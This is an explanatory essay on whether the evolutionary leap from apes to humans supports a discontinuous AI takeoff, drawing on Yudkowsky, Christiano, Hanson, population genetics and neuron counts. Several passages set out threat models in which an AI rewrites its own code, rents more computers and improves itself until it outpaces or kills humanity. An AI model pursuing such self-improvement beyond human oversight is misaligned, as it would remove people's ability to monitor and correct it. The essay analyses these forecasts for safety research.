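# The chimpanzee-to-human leap as an argument for discontinuous AI takeoff

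## The argument and the terms it needs

Humans and chimpanzees are closely related apes that share most of their genes and the general layout of their brains, but only humans have been to the Moon. Several writers on artificial intelligence argue from this contrast that if a modest change to an ape's brain was enough to produce a technological civilisation, a modest change to an AI system might also produce a disproportionately large gain in capability, and past progress would give little warning of it.

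Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the argument's best-known proponent. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that evolution had not been selecting for the things that make humans powerful, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness throughout. The two disagree about how sudden *takeoff* will be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The disagreement matters in practice largely because it affects how much warning people would have. As Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a gradual takeoff would let people test slightly weaker systems first and give governments a chance to react, while a sudden one would force researchers to prepare their safety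 methods without such tests.

### Cousins, and a timeline

Humans did not descend from chimpanzees, although people often describe the contrast as a leap "from chimps to humans". Both lines descend from an older ape population, the *last common ancestor*, and have had equally long to change since then. The anthropologist Michael Wilson (2021), in *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees*, calls chimpanzees and bonobos "our cousins, not our ancestors". Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but the two species behave differently, which makes the ancestor harder to reconstruct. Chimpanzees make tools and sometimes kill their neighbours, while bonobos rarely use tools and no observer has confirmed a killing. Wilson still thinks the ancestor was more like a chimpanzee than like a human, and that it surely lacked language, cooking and habitual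 upright walking. A living chimpanzee is therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, stand-in for the ancestor.

| Event | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 6 million years ago | unknown |
| First *Australopithecus* | 4 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| First *Homo erectus* | 2 million years ago | 1,000 cm³ |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000–200,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |
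| Farming | 12,000 years ago | still *Homo sapiens* |
| Industry | 250 years ago | still *Homo sapiens* |

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, though *Hand before foot*, a study of how the brain maps the hands and feet, reports growing support for a date of seven to nine million years or more. Brains did not start to swell straight away. *Australopithecus*, which *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* dates to about four million years ago, already walked upright, but its brain was no bigger than a living great ape's, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. In the 193 fossils that *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* covers, volume stays nearly flat until about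 two million years ago. The table's figure for *Homo erectus* is a round number for a wide range: *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives 900 to 1,150 cm³ for most populations and only 550 to 775 cm³ for what may be the earliest ones. (*Hominin* means any species on the human line after the split.)

The last two rows matter as much as the first four. Farming began in the final 0.2 per cent of the time since the split, and industry in a far smaller fraction, and neither required a new species. "The leap" therefore has several possible dates, some of them hundreds of thousands of years apart, and anyone who calls it abrupt should say which date they mean.

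### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection makes inherited variants more common when they raise *fitness*, which is roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual leaves. *Selection pressure* is the strength of that effect for a given trait in a given environment. In the simplest model, where offspring copy a parent's variant exactly, a variant that starts in one individual in a hundred and gives its carriers 1 per cent more surviving offspring takes about 460 generations to reach half the population. That is some 11,500 years for an animal with 25-year generations. With a tenth of the advantage, it would take ten times as long. With no advantage, the trait's frequency changes only by chance, even if the trait would have proved valuable a million years later. Selection pressures also change as the environment does. Wilson pictures populations climbing towards nearby peaks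 in a fitness landscape that changes in climate, among other things, keep reshaping.

Developers train neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, by a different procedure. A network contains a very large number of adjustable settings, and its developers choose a measure of error, the *loss*: for example, how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. *Gradient descent* calculates for each setting which direction of change would reduce the loss, and how steeply, and then moves every setting a little in that direction. In symbols,

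θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the settings together, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each setting, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. Computing power, or *compute*, is the amount of arithmetic that developers can afford to spend on it, and more compute buys a larger network, more training examples, or both.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* points out that evolution and gradient descent both move by small local steps, without information about the landscape as a whole. Where the landscape is steep, a small step can still change performance a great deal. But developers also change things that gradient descent doesn't, such as the network's architecture and the loss function, and those changes don't have to be small.

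### Three things that might jump

A "jump" can mean an abrupt change in a mind's design, in its cognitive ability, or in its effect on the world. A jump in one of these need not come with a jump in the others. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) written debate about *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky described a chain from technology to cognition to impact, and denied that smooth progress at one end guarantees smooth progress at the other.

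His example of a seemingly small change in design producing a large gain in ability is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading human Go champion in 2016. Most of its ingredients were already familiar to AI researchers, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. A large gain in ability can also have little impact. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would be much more able than its predecessor but would change very little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines.

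Alexander gives an opposite example, in which steady progress looks sudden. An AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes beyond recognition. People who could see only the effects would be sure that something had suddenly happened, even though the rate of improvement was the same in both years.

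Of the three changes between chimpanzees and humans, the change in effect on the world is the easiest to see. Brains and genomes provide some evidence about the change in design. The change in cognitive ability, which sits between them, is the hardest to measure because no agreed scale runs from chimpanzees to physicists. The research group AI Impacts allows for this difficulty in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human range), where it infers from the human case a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself".

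### Speed is one thing, discontinuity another

A *discontinuous takeoff* is one in which capability or impact lands far above what past trends would have predicted. A *continuous takeoff* follows the earlier trends, even if they are steep and takeoff takes only a few years. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years progress at the old rate would have needed to produce the same improvement. If chess programs' ratings had been rising by 50 points a year and one new program added 250 at once, that would be a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts found a jump of about that size in computer chess in 2007. Jumps worth more than ten years of progress seem to be rare across technologies.

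The measure depends on judging which trend to extend, and that judgement can be badly wrong. Matthew Barnett observes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* that a forecaster who projected eighteenth-century technological progress into the nineteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution.

None of this determines how long a takeoff lasts. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that a fast takeoff can be continuous if progress follows a predictable pattern, and that a slow one can contain surprises. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic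 value, to all of them in about three years, without a sudden jump.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world output, the total value of what the world produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year one. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise precede a two-year one. Barnett notes that output may never double within a year, in which case there is no takeoff to classify.

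The label "slow" has misled many readers. When Alexander wrote in 2022, world output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, nearly seven times as much, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense includes four years of faster growth than the world economy has ever had, followed by a doubling in a single year. In a passage that *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes, he expects the gap between AI that can drive 50 per cent growth and AI that can drive 100 per cent growth to be years, not decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead classifies takeoffs by how long they last, and calls them "slow" only if they take decades or centuries. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, which means lasting months or years.

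The test has two limits that bear on the argument from apes. First, it measures how sharply growth accelerates, so growth that follows a simple rule can still count as a fast takeoff, as it would if an economy doubled in eight years, then in one, then in an eighth of a year. Second, it measures only impact. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI capable of ending the world did so, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems from affecting the economic figures. The test would count that outcome as fast whether the underlying ability had jumped or had risen steadily without showing up in those figures.

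### The premises

AI researcher Richard Ngo summarizes the argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*: humans became much more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, far faster than any species had before, and this supports the idea that AIs will at some point do the same. The full argument needs five premises.

1. The changes to the brain between the last common ancestor and modern humans were small.
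2. The resulting gain in power over the world was large and abrupt.
3. The gain came from better individual minds.
4. Evolution had been selecting for such minds all along, or the case is informative even if it had not.
5. AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way.

So AI capability could jump.

Premises 1 and 2, on design and impact, show only that a small biological difference preceded a very large practical one. A sceptic can accept both while doubting that cognition changed dramatically. Premise 3 adds the missing claim about cognition. One objection to it is that humans succeed as groups. AI Impacts considers it unclear whether that success came from individual intelligence or from language and other means of sharing innovations. If people owe most of their power to knowledge that no single person could have worked out, the comparison is weaker evidence of what a better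 brain can do alone.

Premise 4 has two halves because its defenders have two ways to argue for it. If evolution had selected for general problem-solving for hundreds of millions of years, with modest results until one lineage took off, that would suggest that the returns to better minds really are abrupt. If that selection began only recently, as Christiano believes, the abruptness may reflect only a change in what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky's fallback is that a few genetic changes to an ape opened up a huge range of new abilities, so even if evolution found them by accident, designs with that property exist and AI research might find one.

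Premise 5 applies the result from biology to computing, and most of the difficulty lies in what "relevant" means. Unlike evolution, developers choose their targets, and they want useful products at every stage. Ngo worries that they might still overlook some simple and powerful improvement for years, as evolution arguably did, and then find it when much more computing power is available to exploit it.

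Even if all five premises hold, it follows only that capability *could* jump. A forecast also requires a judgement about how likely a jump is. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after working through the arguments. Christiano never ruled out a fast takeoff, and Alexander reports that he gave it about one chance in three.

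## Yudkowsky's case that small changes to a mind can bring large gains

Yudkowsky set out the comparison with chimpanzees at length in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself at explosive speed. Hanson expected AI to develop as most tools have, through thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought a single project might get far ahead of all the others, and he offered the human lineage as a precedent.

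### The cascade, and Hanson's objection

One of Yudkowsky's posts is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never met an intelligent species. One predicts that hominins will soon transform the planet. The other asks why chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with the hominins, wouldn't do 95 per cent as well. The first observer can only guess. What an animal learns while growing up may compound, or a slightly better ability to form abstractions may let a mind find solutions much faster. Thinking might also have a threshold, so that a single missing part would leave a creature without a whole kind of ability.

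The dialogue makes it easier to believe that a small genetic difference could have huge results, but it doesn't explain how. Yudkowsky tried to explain it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), where he calls human brains "effectively discontinuous" with chimpanzee brains and attributes this to a series of improvements, none of them decisive alone. In his account, modelling other animals' minds led to better models of one's own. These supported recursion (nesting one thought inside another), which made language possible. Language led to politics, which gave an advantage to anyone who could outwit a rival, and wit became attractive to mates. Yudkowsky does not insist on the details, since there is little fossil evidence of what happened in what order. He writes that "We fell up the stairs", meaning that each improvement made the next one easier to reach or more worth having.

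Yudkowsky writes that natural selection continued at the same rate but reached a run of unusually rewarding steps, so the result could look sudden. He gives a similar account of farming, in which settled farmers traded repeatedly, repeated trade created a need for records of debts, and those records became writing. He admits that it is hard to predict which developments will cascade, and that the hominins are a sample of one.

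Hanson did not dispute that human ancestors had stumbled on important innovations in the brain, but he objected that chimpanzees had no way to acquire them. Genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so the innovations could spread only as humans themselves spread. Human inventions can also spread when people imitate and talk to their neighbours. Farming and industry changed the world at least as visibly as better brains had, yet the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller lead over everyone else. Hanson asked what would keep one AI project's discoveries from leaking in the same way.

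Yudkowsky replied that an AI would gain mostly by rewriting its own mental machinery, and that a person cannot install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. This explains why humans might fail to keep up with AIs, but Hanson had asked why, in a world with several AIs, one AI's innovations would not soon spread to the others. He repeated the question.

Yudkowsky (2013) gave a fuller answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He agreed with Hanson that hominins would not have pulled far ahead of other primates if their genetic improvements had been spreading to those primates all along. Whether improvements spread between AIs would depend on how alike the systems are. AIs with similar designs could trade improvements freely, but if every project builds a different kind of mind and guards its research, better code for one is useless to the rest. Yudkowsky leaned towards expecting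 little sharing, mainly because he expected gains so large that a lead of a few days could become unbeatable. However, open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing their algorithms, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view. The chimpanzee precedent is therefore better evidence that AIs could outpace people than that one AI project could outpace the others.

### Why hominin brains grew

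The rest of the 2013 paper is more about *returns* than about who gets ahead. Returns here means how much additional intelligence comes from a given amount of additional work on improving it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a smarter machine, which designs a smarter one still. If each step takes ten times as much work as the one before, the process soon dies out. Yudkowsky looked for signs in the evolution of the hominin brain that the work required had risen in that way, and found none.

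Yudkowsky puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he draws almost nothing from the ratio. He thinks most of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds lies in the brain's *algorithms*, the procedures that its circuits carry out. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He does find it informative that the brain grew at all.

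A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could have gone to the immune system instead. If a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy, the species can evolve a smaller brain and keep the saving, or it can use the saving and additional energy for extra thinking. Similarly, when bulbs become more efficient, a household whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on light, but one that has kept its rooms dim because light is expensive may spend more in total. Economists call this increase the *Jevons paradox*. Hominin brains grew and used more energy while, Yudkowsky infers, their algorithms were improving, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

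Suppose a brain's burden on an animal is proportional to its size, and its benefit depends on size multiplied by efficiency. If the benefit grows as the square root of that product, doubling the efficiency doubles the best size for the brain. If the benefit grows only as the logarithm, so that every tenfold increase in the product adds the same amount, the best size doesn't change. If returns diminish faster than that, the best size shrinks. Growth in brain size is therefore evidence against logarithmic returns, but it is consistent with returns that diminish more slowly.

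Factors besides better algorithms could also have made a larger brain worthwhile: cooking made energy easier to obtain, and cleverer rivals made stupidity a greater disadvantage. Yudkowsky doesn't try to derive a number from the evidence. He notes that the difficulty of delivering large-headed babies may have limited brain size, but also that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people have now, which suggests that selection has not strongly favored size alone in recent times.

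### Missing rivals and short intervals

Yudkowsky argues that if returns on cognitive improvements had fallen steeply, more species should have come close to human intelligence. If full grammar had been far harder to evolve than *protolanguage*, which has words but little grammar, hominins would have been stuck at protolanguage for a very long time, and chimpanzees could have caught up. He contrasts intelligence, a niche that one species dominates, with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is so much better at it than its nearest competitor that it has monopolised the niche.

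The argument assumes that chimpanzees were evolving toward the same abilities as humans, but lagging behind. If talking gave chimpanzees no advantage, they would not have evolved speech, however easy the first step was. Humans also had close competitors, including Neanderthals, until about 40,000 years ago. Humans may lack such competitors today because the others died out.

Yudkowsky also cites the timing of the fossils. He puts 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If the later improvements had been ten times as hard, the second interval should have been far longer. He anticipates the objection that the three species are not equally spaced in ability. He replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain volumes all seem to him to have improved linearly or slightly faster, but he admits that this is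 hand-waving.

Brain volume provides a rough check on the impression. Brains grew by about 550 cm³ in the two million years before *Homo erectus* appeared and by about 350 cm³ in the 1.7 million years after. The later pace is somewhat slower, but some early fossils would justify a smaller starting figure for *Homo erectus*, which would make the later pace the faster one. So the record shows no tenfold slowdown, but it's too coarse to distinguish mildly rising returns from mildly falling ones.

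### The arithmetic of a spreading mutation

A short interval is weak evidence that the changes to the brain were small if selection on brains became much stronger during it. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, so that the last 1.8 million years contained as much selection for better brains as all of animal evolution before them. He thinks a large increase is very likely, though not necessarily one that large. As hominins did more with their brains, their brains had more effect on which of them left offspring. A contest between two humans, for example, is much more likely to be decided by brains, and less by armour, than a contest between two scorpions.

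Could improvements have been getting much harder all the while, with fiercer selection making up the difference? To limit that possibility, he uses two standard results from population genetics. Take a mutation whose carriers leave on average 1 + s offspring for every one that other members of the species leave. Even a useful mutation usually vanishes, because its first few carriers are unlucky. Call its chance of lasting p. In the simplest model, the number of offspring varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), and the mutation disappears only if every offspring's line loses it, so

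1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p).

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s.

A mutation that survives this early danger spreads predictably. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about e^s in each generation. In a population of N, it has to rise from about 1 to N, when there is one carrier, to about N to 1, when there is one individual left without the mutation. That is an increase by a factor of N², which takes

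2 ln(N)/s generations.

Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.1, so the mutation takes about 875 generations to reach everyone. The table adds two weaker mutations and assumes generations of 25 years.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Years to spread | Successive spreads in 6 million years |
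|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 274 |
| 0.003 | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 | 27 |
| 0.0003 | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | 2 |

A weak mutation has to arise many more times before one copy avoids being lost by chance, and that copy then takes much longer to spread. The last column limits chains in which each mutation is useful only once the previous one has become common. It does not limit the total number of changes, since many mutations can spread at the same time. Yudkowsky uses this limit on chains to explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with hardly any new large structures, even if selection on them was intense.

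The formulas rule out the combination of a small mental gap between chimpanzees and humans, a great deal of selection, and steeply falling benefits from each new mutation. If the benefits had fallen steeply, most of the later mutations would never have spread, and the brain would have nearly stopped evolving. Yudkowsky applies this even to a proposal by John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change has become a hundred times faster since farming began, because however fast the mutations accumulated, each still had to be useful enough to spread. He concludes that if there really was an enormous amount of selection, humans are probably enormously cleverer than chimpanzees, and that each gain in ability required roughly as much selection as the one before.

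The formulas, however, describe fitness rather than intelligence. A mutation that improved the mind only slightly could still spread quickly if it led to many more offspring. Yudkowsky concedes that this would happen if everyone competed to mate with whoever seemed even slightly cleverer than the rest. An AI working on a scientific problem would not benefit so disproportionately from being slightly better, so some of the hominins' apparent returns on intelligence might not apply to it. He sees this as a reason to lower the estimate of those returns, but thinks only a strained reading of the hominin record could suggest that they diminish steeply.

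### From evolution's difficulties to engineers'

This argument applies to AI only if the difficulties evolution met are related to those engineers will meet. Yudkowsky treats evolution's difficulties as an upper limit on those of engineers. Natural selection has no foresight, and it has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times because half a wheel is of no use to an animal. Engineers can picture the finished wheel and work backwards from it. He asks readers to imagine car engines improving by selection, with each 2 per cent gain taking a thousand generations to spread and having only a 4 per cent chance of spreading at all. If such an inefficient process could solve a problem with manageable difficulty, people who can plan should be able to solve it too, although evolution had a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

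Suppose engineers take eighty years to build an AI with the general ability of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*.

But an upper limit on how hard each stretch is doesn't settle how hard they are relative to each other. Engineers might find both easier than evolution did, and the first, up to chimpanzee intelligence, so much easier that the two take about the same time. Yudkowsky accepts that this is possible but calls it improbable, because no evidence points to such a specific irregularity. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing, because the two brains are so alike, and thinks it would be odd for engineers to make the cake and then fail at the icing.

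If the ninety years did go by, Yudkowsky says he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind, much as chess programs overtook human players without playing as humans do. Language models fit this exception better than the rule. They learn grammar, history and chemistry from human writing in a single training process, and no hominin acquired its abilities in that order. If engineers are not following evolution's path, the small size of evolution's last step to humans is little evidence of how much work remains.

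### The lockpickers

Evolution's record might also mislead because anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. The step from ape to human could fail on nearly every planet that reaches it, and Earth's success could be a fluke that looks routine only because no one exists to record the failures.

Yudkowsky's reply draws on work by Hanson and on a later analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. He asks readers to imagine a crowd of lockpickers, each with a series of locks to open in a limited time. If one lock is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 200 hours, and another any time from 0 to 20, then among the few people who open both within two hours, the two locks take the same time on average, although the first is ten times as hard. For those who succeed, the time spent on a hard lock therefore doesn't indicate how hard it was. But the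 hard locks tend to divide the available time fairly evenly, so it would be surprising if one of them took almost none of it.

Complex cells and many-celled animals each took around a billion years to appear, as one would expect of a hard step. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are too short to fit that pattern. If five hard steps fell at random over four billion years of life, the chance that any given one took less than five million years is only about half of 1 per cent. Yudkowsky concludes that the last stretch was about as easy for evolution as it looks. He is less confident about earlier stretches, and thinks the long interval between spiders and lizards could include a very improbable step. Even so, a step nearly impossible for blind selection may be easy for an engineer, as the wheel was.

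### Where the explosion comes from

All this evidence concerns whether returns fell steeply. Yudkowsky concludes only that intelligence rose in a straight or slightly upward-curving line as natural selection kept working on brains. His case for an explosion also assumes that an AI could improve itself. By contrast, *Homo erectus* did not choose the mutations that produced its successors. People later invented farming, science and computers, and reinvested the gains in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons.

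The effect of that assumption is easiest to see in symbols. Let I stand for a mind's intelligence and C for all the improving work that has gone into it so far, and suppose that returns are linear, so that I = aC. If the work arrives at a steady rate from outside, as it would under constant selection, I rises in a straight line. If the mind does the work itself, at a rate bI that depends on how intelligent it already is, then

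dI/dt = abI,

and its growth is exponential. With returns that rise even slightly, so that I grows as C to a power above 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, which in practice means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the equation stops it. With square-root returns, the self-improving mind merely advances in a straight line. With logarithmic returns it hardly moves: 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of intelligence, and putting those back in as further work raises the total to 6.915.

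The fossil evidence is therefore consistent with a very wide range of futures. It counts against the logarithmic case, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish square-root returns from linear ones, and a self-improving AI would behave very differently under the two. We also can't infer b, the rate at which an AI of a given intelligence could improve itself, from anything about apes. Even exponential improvement could be slow, since the world economy also grows exponentially, at a few per cent a year.

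Yudkowsky's argument about speed rests on other considerations, which he illustrates with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. When k is just below 1, the reaction levels off. The reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerges after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can rewrite its own code or rent more computers would benefit quickly, while one that had to wait for new chip factories would benefit only after a delay. He also thinks human brains leave a lot of room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

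Yudkowsky expects only a narrow border between AIs that stall without outside help and AIs that break away. The equation doesn't require the border to be narrow. If human researchers contribute work at a steady rate H, the total becomes H + bI, and progress accelerates smoothly as the AI's share grows from negligible to dominant. The takeoff could then be very fast but still continuous, because people could watch the AI's share rise. A discontinuous takeoff requires b itself to jump, for instance because an AI below some level of skill cannot usefully work on AI at all. Yudkowsky puts the probable starting point somewhere above an improved evolutionary search program and well below a machine equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann running at high speed, and says the estimate rests mostly on ignorance.

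### Is it the argument of 2008?

Yudkowsky announced the paper in *New report*, calling it a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to his debate with Hanson. Much of the material is the same. The Chicago reactor example and the prediction that something important changes once AIs can do AI research both come from *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. But the paper's argument about the evolution of the brain is different and more cautious.

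In 2008 Yudkowsky treated natural selection as working at a steady rate, and argued that the hominins' rapid ascent showed that some stretches of the search for better minds are unusually rewarding. This was already in some tension with his account of the cascade, in which politics increased the pressure to outwit others. In his 2013 paper he separates the total amount of selection, which has mathematical limits, from the part that acts on brains, which he says almost certainly grew. He concludes that stronger selection could explain the seeming acceleration, so nobody can firmly conclude that improvements to the brain became easier or more rewarding as they accumulated.

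That takes away much of the support for a jump. The earlier version, if correct, is direct evidence that a few steps in the design of minds can bring disproportionate gains. The later one shows at most that gains did not become much harder to achieve, so the case for a jump has to rest on self-improvement. Christiano's objection about changing selection has less force against the later version, which already assumes something similar. Yudkowsky answered Christiano directly in their 2021 debate. The paper is equally careful about how much of humanity's success to credit to individual brains and how much to a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge.

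### Thresholds: the version of 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The current version of the chimpanzee comparison appears in the book's online supplement, on a page that answers "Probably" to its title question, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*

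Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI progress can look smooth. For example, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, has risen roughly exponentially. But a smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. A little more uranium can push a reactor's neutron multiplication factor, k, past 1, and the chain reaction then grows instead of dying out. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a *threshold effect* and think the human brain passed at least one. The human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's, with no special module for engineering. Hominin brains became slightly bigger and better at each step, and a vast gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards.

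This brings back the jump that the 2013 paper did not need, and it gives brain size a different role. In 2013 Yudkowsky held that the fourfold difference in size "tells us very little", because the important changes were almost certainly in the algorithms. The supplement calls a three- or fourfold difference in size the main difference in gross anatomy, and describes the human brain as a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. It says that a model three or four times larger than today's might or might not be enough. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, adds that the birth canal limited the growth of human brains, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

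Developers have already made several enlargements of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a network) and that GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a thousandfold increase, or five successive fourfold ones. They cite the figures to show how quickly a fourfold increase can arrive. The figures also show that a fourfold increase is not generally enough to produce a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, although one that crossed a threshold still might be.

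They say nobody knows where such a threshold lies. For humans it may have been communication, the abstract concepts that made communication valuable, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. The missing piece might instead be long-term memory, or the ability to build better AIs. This position is candid, but it makes the argument hard to test, because years of smooth progress cannot count against a threshold that may always lie further ahead.

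Given this uncertainty, the authors argue that people should act before AI is visibly close to surpassing them. Hominins, they write, took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to do the rest. They add that their central claim does not depend on any of this. It requires only that AI keep improving, at whatever speed, until it surpasses humanity.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, questions whether the book can do without a jump so easily. She complains that it gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and then relies on it throughout. She also disputes the book's claim that humanity will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, arguing that if AI improves continuously, even if quickly, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost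 no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), points out that the book's story of catastrophe deliberately features AIs that cannot improve themselves much. It compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. However much engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft, they have only one chance to deflect it, because a miss kills everyone. Collier answered in the comments that she had overstated her claim about an intelligence explosion. She still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AI with general human ability and the systems before it.

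## How different the brains are and how quickly the difference arose

The argument's first two premises are that the change to the brain was small and that the gain in power was large and abrupt. Researchers can check both against brains, genomes, skulls and tools. The evidence gives some support to each, but the brain's growth and most of the gain in power happened at very different times.

### Counting neurons

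For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In 2007, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior researchers where the figure came from, and none could name an original source (Herculano-Houzel 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*). Researchers usually count cells by sampling very thin slices of tissue and extrapolating, which works badly for whole brains because cell density varies greatly between regions.

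Herculano-Houzel's team gets round the problem by turning the brain into soup. They cut preserved tissue into a few large divisions and break each one down in a salty detergent. *All brains are made of this* describes how the detergent bursts the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei is the number of cells. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei visible under a microscope, and a marker for NeuN, a protein found in most neurons, picks out the neurons. If a millionth of the soup holds 60,000 nuclei on average, and half of them carry NeuN, that piece of brain had 30 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that a human-sized brain takes about a month. The method destroys all information about where each cell was.

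The usual comparison is between an average of 86 billion neurons for humans and 28 billion for chimpanzees, a ratio of about three. Both numbers are uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the mathematician Alain Goriely points out that the human figure comes from four male brains, with counts between 79 and 95 billion, and calculates that the true average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained why it was lower. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives the chimpanzee figure as a prediction from the rule that relates brain size to neuron number in other primates, not as a count. If the prediction is right, Goriely's range of 61 to 99 billion for humans puts the ratio between 2.2 and 3.5.

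That rule is what Herculano-Houzel means when she calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". In each group of mammals, the brain's mass M grows with its number of neurons N roughly as

M ∝ N^a.

For rodents the exponent a is about 1.55, because their neurons get larger as they become more numerous. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore 35 times as heavy. For primates a is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as heavy. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a 35-kilogram brain, several times heavier than a blue whale's. The primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram brain, so the human count is within 8 per cent of what one would expect for a primate with a brain that large.

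The rule also makes the human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer responsible for much of perception and thought, look less exceptional. The cortex accounts for 82 per cent of the brain's mass but only 19 per cent of its neurons, and its share of neurons is similar in many other mammals. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The primate rule fits the cortex alone less closely, though, predicting 25 billion neurons where the team counted 16 billion.

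"Scaled up" therefore describes the number and density of cells, and doesn't mean that they are wired as they would be in an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

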